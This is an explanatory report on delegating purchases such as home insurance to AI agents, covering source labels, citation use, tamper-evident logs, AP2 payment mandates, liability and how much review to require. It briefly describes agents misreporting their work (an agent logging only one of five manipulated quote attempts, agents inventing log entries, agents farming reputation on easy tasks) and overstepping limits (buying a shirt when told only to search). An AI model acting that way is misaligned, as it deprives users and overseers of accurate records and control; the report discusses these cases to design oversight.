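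Some models recognise a weak source but lose that information when they pass on their findings. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly, it identified 97 of the 100 weak sources. It then wrote a summary and, in a second step, answered from that summary without seeing the pages, treating 76 of the 100 claims as established. That number fell to 3 when the researchers attached the model's own judgement of the source to the summary.

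Correct labels from a stronger model worked even better. Four OpenAI models that received labels from Claude Opus treated none of 400 weakly sourced claims as established and accepted all 384 well-sourced ones. The labels worked as well when written as a fixed English sentence as they did in a structured data field. But a label preserves a judgement about the sources and doesn't make it more accurate. The models also followed wrong labels, accepting 159 of 164 weak claims that a less capable model had marked as independent.

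If one agent researches insurance and another buys it, the message "three sites confirm flood cover" doesn't tell the buying agent whether the sites share a source or whether the first agent read the policy. "Three sites list flood cover, all using the same insurer data, and I have not read the policy" would give the buying agent a reason to stop. Real cases will be harder than the test, because the researchers showed the models which pages cited which and passed on only one claim at a time. On the open web, an agent first has to work out which sites copied from others.

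### What users do with citations

Few people open the sources that AI systems cite. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to Google results pages that had an AI-written summary. Many of these searches probably involved little risk, so people may check sources more often before a riskier decision, such as buying insurance.

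Two experiments found more checking, but it was still uncommon. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that 303 people inspected the citations in 9.8% of the chatbot answers that had any. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. Even with the system whose references received the most attention, students clicked on only about 12% of them. The students mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5.

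People describe themselves as more careful than this. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US users of AI for *When Should I Trust This?*, and most said they verified answers at least some of the time. Both findings may be true, since "some of the time" could mean one answer in ten, and people can check a claim by searching elsewhere instead of opening the agent's links.

Citations can increase trust even when they are bad. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-generated search results to 4,927 people in the United States. Reference links raised trust just as much when they were broken as when they were valid. Ding and colleagues found that even randomly chosen citations raised trust, though less than valid ones did. People who checked citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have revealed problems, or people who already had doubts may have been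 more likely to check.

It is less clear whether more citations produce more trust. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, five citations raised trust no more than one did. *Search Arena* (2025), which collected over 12,000 votes between pairs of AI answers, found that people preferred answers with more citations. Irrelevant citations were associated with preference almost as strongly as supporting ones (0.27 compared with 0.29 on the study's scale). The votes measure preference rather than trust, and answers with more citations may have been better in other ways.

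How an interface presents a source also matters. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations opened a window showing the steps and results of the data analysis behind each claim. Participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate with these citations than with no explanation, as good citations should lead them to do. Warren and colleagues' experiment with 5,151 people was less encouraging. Indicators of sources and confidence had only small effects, which disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

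Both results could be true if people benefit from seeing the evidence but not from a sign that it exists. If so, the insurance agent should show the relevant clause beside its claim instead of only linking to the policy document.

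## Records of what was authorised and done

Suppose the user's house floods ten months after the purchase, and the insurer refuses to pay because policy B excludes floods. The user remembers asking for flood cover, the insurer has a valid order for policy B, and the agent's company has a trace of the run. To decide who is responsible, someone has to establish what the user authorised, what the agent saw and what it did. They also need proof that nobody has changed the records since.

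An ordinary trace can cover the first three points, but the company that stores it could edit it. A tamper-evident record lets other people detect such edits.

### A log with three entries

Tamper-evident logs rely on hash functions, which turn any text into a short code of fixed length called a hash. Changing a single character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters, but the table below uses invented four-character hashes for brevity.

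Each entry's hash covers its own text and the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry n = SHA-256(text of entry n + hash of entry n − 1)

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User authorises one home policy, flood cover required, at most $450 a year | none | 3fa9 |
| 2 | Agent opens the policy B document, whose hash is 7c1e | 3fa9 | b20d |
| 3 | Agent pays the insurer $440 for policy B | b20d | 91e6 |

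The agent's company then signs the last hash, 91e6, with a private key that only the company holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Because 91e6 depends on b20d, which depends on 3fa9, one signature covers all three entries. Finally, the company deposits the signed hash with another party, such as a timestamping service or the user. The other party learns nothing about the purchase from the hash.

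Suppose the company deletes "flood cover required" from entry 1. Anyone who recomputes the entry's hash might get e47b, but entry 2 still contains 3fa9, so the edit is obvious. The company could hide the edit by recomputing all three hashes, which would make the last one 58c2. Unlike an outsider, the company has the key, so it can sign 58c2. Only the deposited copy of 91e6 then shows that the log has changed. Finding out which entry changed would take a copy of the earlier log or its hashes.

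A deposited hash protects only the log entries written before the deposit. A company that deposits a hash once a day has up to a day to rewrite new entries undetected, so the safest time to deposit the user's authorisation is before the agent starts work.

*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) and *The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026) propose formats for such logs. Both are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops many internet standards. They are proposals by individuals, not standards, and each lapses after six months unless its author renews it.

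In Stone's draft format, an entry's hash covers its number, session, type of action, tool, cost and time, plus the previous hash, but not the tool's input or output. Somebody could change the recorded policy text from "excludes flood" to "covers flood", and the log would still pass the check. The draft also puts the checking program in the same file as the log. A dishonest company could supply a program that always reports success, so a user should run their own copy.

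Msebenzi's draft does better here because the signed part of each tool call includes a hash of the tool's inputs. But a hash of the result is optional, so a valid record might not establish what the agent saw.

### What the log cannot prove

A valid log shows that the entries haven't changed since the deposit, but they could have been false from the start. Stone acknowledges that a malicious agent could invent actions and still produce a valid chain. The operator also supplies the timestamps, and nothing in the file proves whose key signed it.

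A valid log also doesn't prove that nothing is missing. The links reveal whether an entry was removed later, but they can't reveal an action that was never recorded. An agent that tried five roof dates to get a cheaper quote could record only the last one. Msebenzi's draft requires entries for blocked, refused and failed actions as well as successful ones, since a log of successes can't show that a safeguard ever stopped anything. But the draft has the agent's operator sign the records, and a dishonest operator could ignore the rule.

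Records from other parties can reveal entries missing from an agent's log and help check the entries it contains. If an insurer's system received five quote requests and the agent's log contains one, the log is incomplete. If the log records a $440 payment and the card statement shows the same amount on the same day, the entry is probably true.

Even a true and complete log doesn't show that the decision was sound. Someone still has to check whether the flood clause supports the agent's claim, but the log can make that check possible months later. If somebody has kept the policy document, they can compare its hash with the one in the log to see whether it is the version the agent opened.

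### What each party signs when an agent pays

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It has since donated the protocol to an industry association, as Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* explains. The FIDO Alliance is using AP2 and a contribution from Mastercard as a starting point for standards that its working groups are still developing.

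The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary software with no language model therefore has to do all the checking. The user also gives consent on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls.

What the user signs is called a mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. If the user is present at the end, they see the finished order and sign a closed mandate of each type. If they want the agent to buy in their absence, they sign open mandates that set limits, and the agent later signs the closed ones. For policy B, bought while the user was away, the records would be:

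| Record | Signed by | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | User | Which products and sellers the agent may choose |
| Open payment mandate | User | Limits on the amount, the payee and the card |
| Checkout | Insurer | The insurer offered policy B for $440 |
| Closed checkout mandate | Agent | The agent accepted that offer |
| Closed payment mandate | Agent | The agent approved a payment of $440 to that insurer |
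| Checkout receipt | Insurer | Whether the insurer accepted the order |
| Payment receipt | Payment processor | Whether the payment succeeded |

Hashes connect these records. Both closed mandates contain the hash of the insurer's signed checkout, and each is linked to its open mandate. Each receipt contains the hash of the closed mandate it was issued for. If the insurer later altered the checkout to claim it had offered policy B for $480, the checkout's hash would no longer match the one in the closed mandates.

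The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without the matching private key. The mandates should expire as soon as the task allows, and in the specification's examples they last an hour.

"Signed by the user" can be misleading, because AP2 allows the agent's company to sign on the user's behalf after the user consents on a screen the company runs. The signature then proves that the company recorded the user's consent. This may satisfy an insurer, but it is weaker evidence in a dispute between the user and that company.

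### At most $450, with flood cover

The price limit is easy to express because AP2 has a standard constraint for the payment amount. The user would sign a maximum of 45,000 cents ($450). If the insurer added $25 in tax to the $440 premium, the $465 payment would fail the check. For a policy with monthly payments, the user would also need AP2's separate limit on total spending, because the first constraint applies to each payment individually.

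AP2 has no standard constraint for flood cover. The user could handle it in several ways:

- They could list the policies the agent may buy. The insurer would then reject any other, but somebody would have to find out which policies cover floods before the user signed.
- They could use a new constraint, "flood cover required". AP2 lets anyone define one by specifying its name, its format and how to test it. But an insurer that didn't recognise it would have to treat it as failed. The insurer could then ask the user to come back and approve the finished order in person.
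- They could mention flood cover only in their conversation with the agent. The agent could then buy a $440 policy that excludes floods, and every signature and check would be valid.

The new constraint would be the most useful if insurers adopted it, because an insurer would have to test its policy against the requirement before selling the policy. A refusal that brings the user back is also a good outcome for a purchase like this one, though the user would still need to check the flood clause as well as the price.

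AP2's designers argue that the constraints limit the damage even if someone manipulates the agent into choosing badly. That is true for a phone case, where the most the user can lose is the price, but the $450 limit on insurance doesn't cap the user's losses from an uninsured flood.

### Do these records settle disputes?

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (August 2026), Aashis Luitel argues that payment records can all be accurate and still not resolve a dispute. He describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The shop has an order from the user's account, the agent's company has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge, but none of these records connects the charge to the task.

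One cause is that websites often give an agent's software a digital access token that keeps working for weeks. The shop sees a valid token and has no way of knowing that today's instruction was only to search. Luitel lists five things that would have to be in place, and AP2 supplies some of them:

| Requirement | What AP2 supplies |
|---|---|
| A link between the user's account, the agent and the task | The signed limits include the agent's key, but need not include the user's original request |
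| Limits specific to the task | Limits on products, sellers, amounts and dates |
| Links across the transaction | Hashes that connect the checkout, mandates and receipts |
| A check before each action | A check before the purchase and payment, but not before other steps |
| Records whose later alteration others can detect | Signatures on the mandates, checkout and receipts |

Google does not seem to have replied to the article directly. AP2's specification offers the records as evidence and leaves the rules for resolving disputes to others. It also leaves open how long companies should keep the records and how a user would obtain them.

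AP2 would help with the shirt more than the article's headline suggests. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol, a set of online shopping rules that works with AP2, a seller that has agreed to use mandates must refuse any purchase without one. An agent allowed only to search would have no mandate to show. A shop that accepts ordinary access tokens could still let the purchase through, but the missing mandate would then support the user's complaint.

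The criticism is harder to answer for policy B. The user did authorise a purchase, but disputes whether this was the right one. The agent turns the request into mandates, and if it leaves out flood cover, the user has to notice the omission on the approval screen. Since most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command, many users would probably miss the omission. The signed record would then count against them, because it would show that they had approved only a limit on price.

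Luitel also discusses the AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill that Mark Warner introduced in July 2026. The bill would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records, and would direct the US standards agency NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying a user's authorisation. It would not expressly require records that link the agent's company, the seller and the payment service.

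### Who pays for a mistake

As of late 2026, the user usually pays when an AI agent buys the wrong thing. According to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, banks treat an agent like a person to whom the customer has handed their card, so the customer has still authorised the payment even if the purchase is wrong. Kiplinger names American Express as the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. It also passes on advice to cap an agent's spending by giving it a separate account with a limited balance.

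That account comes mainly from one interview, with the head of the identity-verification company Nametag, and rules may differ between banks and countries. Bramwell (2026) calls the legal protections "murky" in *Can You Get Your Money Back*. Even a successful card dispute would return only the $440, so a user with a flooded house would need to claim against the insurer or the agent's company.

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns a company's own chatbot. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the same answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied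 in time, but could not get the refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found the company responsible for everything on its website. It ruled that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

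A company that has the relevant records and doesn't produce them can lose to a customer with a screenshot. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, with no hash or signature, and an Air Canada representative had already admitted by email that it was misleading. The airline relied on contract terms without providing them, so that defence failed. It also gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, and the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 a flight.

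The ruling has limited reach and, as Business Law Today notes, is not a court decision. It would be most relevant to policy B if the insurer's chatbot had told the user that the policy covered floods. If the user's agent misread an accurate policy, the insurer misrepresented nothing, and the ruling doesn't address whether the agent's company would be liable. It is also unclear whether a customer has relied on a false statement if only their agent read it. AP2's documentation lists the user, the agent's developer, the seller, the card issuer and the payment processor as parties who might be accountable.

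### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's rules on logging and human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The developer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The appliedAI Institute describes the same minimum for organisations that use the system.

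Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for problems, stay aware of automation bias, override outputs and stop the systems. Article 26 requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment from July, set new starting dates:

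| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by these dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

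The high-risk uses in Annex III include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) summarises. In insurance, the annex covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies but not home policies, so an agent that shops for home cover would probably not be high-risk. The user would also have none of the duties that apply to organisations using AI, because those duties exclude people using it for personal, non-professional purposes.

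Even for high-risk systems, Articles 12 and 19 don't require tamper-evident logs. Stone presents his format as a way to satisfy Article 19, but a company could comply with an ordinary log. The six-month minimum could also be too short for insurance, since the flood in this example came after ten months.

### The privacy cost of detailed records

A trace that would settle a dispute also contains a lot about the user. For a home insurance purchase, it could include their address, details of the house, past claims and anything else the agent read, such as emails. The longer a company keeps it, the more people could see or steal it.

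AP2 limits this by showing each party only what it needs. The insurer receives the checkout mandate, and the payment companies receive the payment mandate. The agent also reveals only the relevant parts of each mandate, so if the user had approved five policies, the insurer selling policy B would not see the other four.

The separation fails when one company has several roles. An insurer that processes its own payments could see that the user was willing to pay $450 for a policy it had offered at $440. By then it has already signed the price, but it could use the information when quoting for renewal.

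Storing hashes instead of contents also protects privacy. Msebenzi's format records hashes of what the agent sent to a tool and, optionally, of what came back. But somebody has to keep the original, because the policy's text can't be recovered from its hash. Hashes give little protection to information that is easy to guess, because someone who suspects that the agent sent a particular address could hash the same input and check for a match. AP2 prevents this by adding random data before hashing, while Msebenzi's format hashes the raw value.

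Another option is to remove sensitive details before storing the log. Stone requires this for fields with names such as "password" or "token", but his list doesn't include addresses or past claims. Removing those would protect the user but could destroy the evidence that the agent had insured the wrong house.

A log built from hashes allows a compromise, because the company can delete the contents and keep the hashes, and the chain will still pass the check. The user can keep the signed authorisation, the policy document and the receipts. If the house floods, the user can produce these originals, and the hashes will show that nobody has altered them.

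## Deciding how much autonomy to give

Signed records help the user after a flood. Before the agent starts work, the user has to decide which steps it may take alone.

### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five levels of autonomy and name each after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | How the insurance purchase would work |
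|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user runs the search and asks the agent for help, such as a summary of a policy |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent divide the work, and the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks for the user's preferences, such as how high a deductible they would accept |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to take a serious step, such as paying |
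| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one work unattended on a simple job. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may run all day without supervision, while one that can send emails and pay for things may often stop to ask the user.

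Capability still limits which levels of autonomy make sense. Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy by having an agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then with more and more help until it succeeds often enough. This test measures how much autonomy the agent is capable of handling, rather than how much its developer chose to give it.

The levels describe a whole agent, but a user may want level 5 for reading comparison sites and level 4 for paying. To choose a level for each task, the user needs to know when a review is worth the effort.

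### When a review pays

Let p be the chance that the agent is right and L the average loss from an error. Without a review, errors cost (1 − p) × L on average. A review that catches a share d of the errors prevents that share of the loss, so if the review costs c, it pays when

(1 − p) × d × L > c

Suppose the agent buys a policy that excludes floods, and there is a 2.5% chance of an $80,000 flood before the user finds out. The average loss is then L = $2,000. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) calculates the cost of a review by multiplying the time it takes by the reviewer's labour cost and an allowance for overheads. If the user values their time at $60 an hour, a five-minute check costs c = $5.

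The table gives the average loss that a review prevents, before subtracting its cost.

| Agent is right | Review catches 13.6% of errors | Review catches 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 97% of the time | $8.16 | $48 |
| 99.5% of the time | $1.36 | $8 |

The 13.6% is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers rejected in a coding study. Here it only illustrates a weak review. The 80% is an assumption about a user who reads the flood clause and the exclusions.

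Review is worth its $5 cost in every case except the weak review of the more reliable agent. The weak review is worth the cost if the agent errs in more than about 1.8% of purchases, and the careful review is worth it if the agent errs in more than about 0.3%.

A small difference in skill at catching errors can decide whether a review pays. With the more reliable agent, a user who catches 51% of errors saves $5.10 per review and should always check, while one who catches 49% saves $4.90 and should never check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) proves that small differences can cause such abrupt changes in a broad class of models where people choose between doing a task themselves, delegating it, and delegating it with checks. Someone slightly worse at checking may therefore stop checking altogether without being lazy or misjudging the agent.

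The rule leaves out false alarms, in which the user rejects a good policy. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) includes them in an earlier method for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. If the user rejects 5% of good policies and spends 90 minutes repeating the search each time, false alarms add about $4.37 to the average cost of a review. The weak review then loses money even when the agent is right only 97% of the time.

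### Mistakes the user can undo

If the user could undo 90% of mistakes for free, the average loss would fall from $2,000 to $200. Even the careful review would then prevent only $4.80 of losses at p = 0.97, slightly less than it costs.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reversibility is a property of the action. It depends on what the tool does and how much effort it takes to undo, not on who authorised it. For example, a deleted file is just as hard to recover when the user approved the deletion.

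The law can make some purchases reversible. The UK guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* mentions statutory rights that apply when consumers change their minds. But a right to cancel within a few weeks doesn't help a user who first learns of the flood exclusion ten months later. The 90% should therefore include only mistakes that somebody would notice in time. If the user would notice a mistake only by reviewing the purchase, the right to cancel is not a reason to skip the review.

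### Doing the task by hand

The user could also choose the policy without the agent, but people make mistakes too. Suppose the user would need 90 minutes, worth $90, and would choose correctly 95% of the time. With an agent that is right 97% of the time, the average costs are:

| Approach | User's time | Loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose by hand | $90 | $100 | $190 |
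| Use the agent without a review | $0 | $60 | $60 |
| Use the agent with the weak review | $5 | $51.84 | $56.84 |
| Use the agent with the careful review | $5 | $12 | $17 |

These totals assume that correcting a mistake costs nothing. If the user starts again by hand whenever they find one, the total for the careful review rises to about $22. Choosing by hand becomes the cheapest option only if the agent is right less than about two thirds of the time. A former insurance broker who needed 15 minutes and was right 99.8% of the time would spend about $19 choosing by hand, so the agent would save them less than $2.

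Reviews take much longer for professional work. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on tasks from many occupations, estimated that experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred its work to the expert's 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

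This is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. With the weaker GPT-4o, the expert would have been slower than without AI.

Both models are old, and experts could often repair a draft instead of starting again. But better models can't remove the 109 minutes of review. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) points out that even an instant and perfect model could make this process only about 3.7 times as fast. A large further gain would have to come from reviewing faster or skipping some reviews. Reviews could be faster if, for example, the agent showed the clause behind each claim.

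### Granting autonomy by type of action

Users can sort the agent's actions by how much harm a mistake could do and whether they could undo it, then set a rule for each type, since few will calculate the value of reviewing every action.

| Action | Possible loss | Can the user undo it? | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read comparison sites | A little time | There is nothing to undo | Act alone |
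| Fill in a quote form | A misleading price, or a disputed claim later | Usually, until the purchase | Act alone, but ask about unknown facts |
| Send past claims to an insurer | Privacy | No | Ask once for each insurer |
| Buy a policy | An uninsured flood | Only if they notice in time | Show the flood clause and ask |
| Cancel the old policy | A period without cover | Perhaps not | Ask, and wait until the new policy starts |

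*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends letting an agent have standing permission for routine, reversible work, but granting permission for high-stakes work only when needed and only for that task. IMDA, the Singapore agency behind a governance framework for AI agents, advises organisations to require human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions.

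The user can also cap spending, both per purchase and in total. Tomašev and colleagues suggest low caps for agents that have not yet earned trust. When an agent buys insurance, a cap doesn't limit the loss from an uninsured flood, so the user still has to check what the policy covers.

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats autonomy as drawing on an organisation's limited budgets of money, risk and human attention. Attention matters because asking people for more reviews can make each review worse. If an agent has a 97% chance of being right (p = 0.97) and a mistake loses $2,000 (L = $2,000), a review with the 17% detection rate of Anthropic's testers early in a session prevents $10.20 of losses on average. With their 5% rate after many requests, a review prevents $3, which is less than it costs.

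Users make better use of their attention by reviewing an agent's plan before its individual steps, because one correction to the plan can change all the later steps. For example, if the agent plans to compare insurance policies on "water damage" cover, the user can change this to flood cover before the agent reads any policies. The user should still check the result before an important purchase.

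For low-stakes, reversible actions, the user can check a random sample. If an agent makes mistakes in 5% of its actions and a check catches 80% of mistakes, a user who checks 30 random actions has about a 71% chance of finding at least one mistake. Sampling can reveal a recurring problem, but it won't prevent a particular loss, so it is unsuitable for a purchase like policy B. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an article on AI in software security, proposes as a hypothesis to test that sampling will catch more errors than approving each action when there are many actions.

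Sampling can also pay when each action seems too minor to review, because later actions may build on earlier mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this with an average cost per action of

c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions without a review, h is the harm from an unreviewed action before mistakes spread, and β is how strongly they spread. The model assumes that a review prevents all the harm from an action. With c = $5, h = $2 and β = 1.5, reviewing every action or none costs $5 per action, but reviewing half costs $4.25. Users may lower the cost further by reviewing the actions that many later ones depend on, such as the agent's summary of the flood clause.

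### Widening and narrowing autonomy

The user can give an agent more autonomy for one type of action as checked results accumulate. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, recommends keeping a register of what the team has delegated, how much autonomy it gave, why, and what resulted. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks, so a user shouldn't let an agent buy policies just because it has a good record of comparing prices.

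Under the 3/n bound, an agent would need about 960 correct insurance purchases in a row to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.3%, the level at which the careful review is no longer worth its cost. A household should therefore keep reviewing its insurance purchases. For a phone case, a mistake might cost $20 and a one-minute check $1. If the check catches 80% of mistakes, it is no longer worth its cost once the error rate falls below about 6%, which the agent can show with about 50 correct orders in a row.

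A better agent may save time without reducing the number of mistakes that get through. In Lijo's model, people check less as the agent improves, so the share of its work containing an error they miss stays the same. Improvements reduce that share only once the agent is reliable enough for people to stop checking altogether.

Narrowing autonomy is harder in practice because it means more work for the user. *HAIF* warns that organisations under pressure tend to keep delegating more, and recommends making it routine to take work back from an agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic rules that suspend permissions after a sudden drop in performance.

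One failure can change how much review an agent needs. Suppose a broker's agent has bought 100 policies without an error. If every error rate seemed equally plausible at the start, the best estimate of its error rate is about 1%. If the next purchase is wrong, the estimate rises to about 1.9%, which is enough to make even the weak review worth $5. The cause of the error also matters. A misread exclusion is a reason to check exclusions more closely, but it is little evidence about the agent's price comparisons.

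A new model version, tool or website can also make an agent's past record unreliable. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. These would need renewal after such changes. A user can likewise go back to reviewing the agent's work more closely after an update.

The user's own checking needs testing too. IMDA recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests planting known mistakes to see whether reviewers catch them. If a reviewer never rejects anything from an agent known to make errors, the approval step is probably not preventing many of them.

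### When the error rate is uncertain

The rule requires a value for p, which users rarely know. They should use the average of the error rates they consider plausible, rather than the most likely or the lowest one. If a user thinks an agent's error rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 10%, the average is 5.25%, and the careful review prevents an expected $84 of losses.

Trusting the agent too much also tends to do more harm than trusting it too little. An unnecessary review wastes at most $5, but skipping the careful review when the agent is right 97% of the time costs $43 on average. Lijo finds a similar imbalance when people can choose how long to check. In one example, a person who underestimates the error rate by a factor of ten loses about 33 minutes per task, while one who overestimates it by the same factor loses about 7.

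Lijo also tested what happens when a reviewer is given the wrong error rate. An AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. It could look up the original figures, and its instructions stated the cost of a lookup and of a missed error. In 40 briefs, the true error rate was 30%. When the instructions gave the true rate, no errors got through. When they gave 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure.

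The reviewer corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so its failures came from not looking one up. Adding a warning that the stated error rate was unverified made little difference. This was one AI model following explicit costs, and people may respond differently. But anyone who hands reviews to a second agent has a reason not to pass on an optimistic estimate of the first agent's reliability.

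If an agent could accurately estimate its chance of being right, it could apply the rule itself and ask for a review only when it was worthwhile, much as a model can abstain when its confidence is below a threshold. Agents' stated confidence is still too unreliable for this to replace the user's own rules.

### Ruinous losses and harm to others

The rule treats a 2.5% chance of losing $80,000 as equal to a certain loss of $2,000. A household with $10,000 in savings could cover the smaller loss but might have to sell its home after the larger one. *GDPval*'s calculation of time saved has a similar gap because it leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes. Raters judged about 3% of GPT-5's failures on *GDPval* tasks to be catastrophic, for example because the model gave a wrong diagnosis.

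Users may also set L too low because they base it on mistakes they have seen. A company that had recorded only small trading errors would not have predicted a loss like Knight Capital's in 2012, when faulty automated trading cost the firm $460 million. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* cites this case as an example of an extreme financial loss.

Users can set a maximum acceptable chance for any loss they could not bear. Suppose a household accepts at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of an uninsured flood because of the agent. An unreviewed agent that is right 97% of the time leaves a chance of 0.03 × 0.025, or about 1 in 1,300. The careful review reduces this to about 1 in 6,700, within the limit, but the weak one reduces it only to about 1 in 1,500. If no affordable review met the limit, the household could ask the insurer to confirm the flood cover in writing, or choose a policy whose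 wording is easier to check.

The person who decides whether to review may not bear the whole loss. Suppose a landlord's agent, which is right 99.5% of the time, buys insurance for a building and its tenants' belongings. If an error costs the landlord $2,000 on average, the weak review prevents only $1.36 of the landlord's losses. If the error also costs the tenants $6,000, the review prevents $5.44 in total losses and is worth doing. Huang and colleagues describe the same conflict between workers and employers, where a worker may save effort by skipping checks the employer would want.

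Adding the tenants' losses to L corrects the calculation but doesn't give them a say in how much autonomy the agent gets. They might not accept a risk that the landlord considers reasonable, especially if the landlord keeps the savings. When an agent's mistake could seriously harm other people, those people have a claim to help set its limits.

### Losing the ability to check

Delegation can also change the numbers in the rule over time. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses how automating industrial processes can expand the problems with human operators instead of removing them. Tomašev and colleagues apply the point to AI agents. If people handle only the rare difficult cases, they lose the routine practice that would prepare them for these.

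Suppose a user's detection rate falls from 80% to 40% because they no longer read policies themselves. With an agent that is right 99.5% of the time, the value of a review falls from $8 to $4, which is less than the review costs. The user then stops checking and gets even less practice. Each decision looks sensible, but the user may be unable to check a later, less reliable agent.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people should occasionally do tasks that an agent could have done. For insurance, this would be far more work for the user than a review. A smaller exercise is to read the exclusions and decide whether the policy covers flooding before looking at the agent's answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers record their own judgement first, which should also make them less likely to just agree with the agent.

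### Decisions people may want to keep

Some writers argue that reliability alone can't justify delegation. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, sets out five conditions:

- The user has authorised the delegation and can withdraw it.
- The agent's authority has clear limits, such as a spending limit.
- The user can find out what the agent did and why.
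- The user can interrupt, challenge or revise its actions.
- The user keeps the practical ability to supervise and judge.

An agent that finds the best policy every year would still fail the first condition if it renewed the policy under a default setting the user never chose. These conditions help explain why the students in Pochampally and colleagues' study objected when an agent sent an adequate email without asking.

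The last condition is the hardest to apply. Mateescu doesn't specify how much skill people would need to keep, and many could not read an insurance policy well before they had an agent. Mateescu cites a survey of 666 people in which frequent users of AI tools tended to do worse on critical thinking, but the survey didn't cover agents and can't show whether AI use was the cause. Mateescu also accepts that delegation is often necessary when a task is complex.

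*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that risks to people grow as they give up more control, and that developers should avoid systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. It argues for agents that leave people some control. An AI insurance agent that works within a spending limit and a list of approved actions would not be fully autonomous in this sense, so the argument doesn't rule it out.

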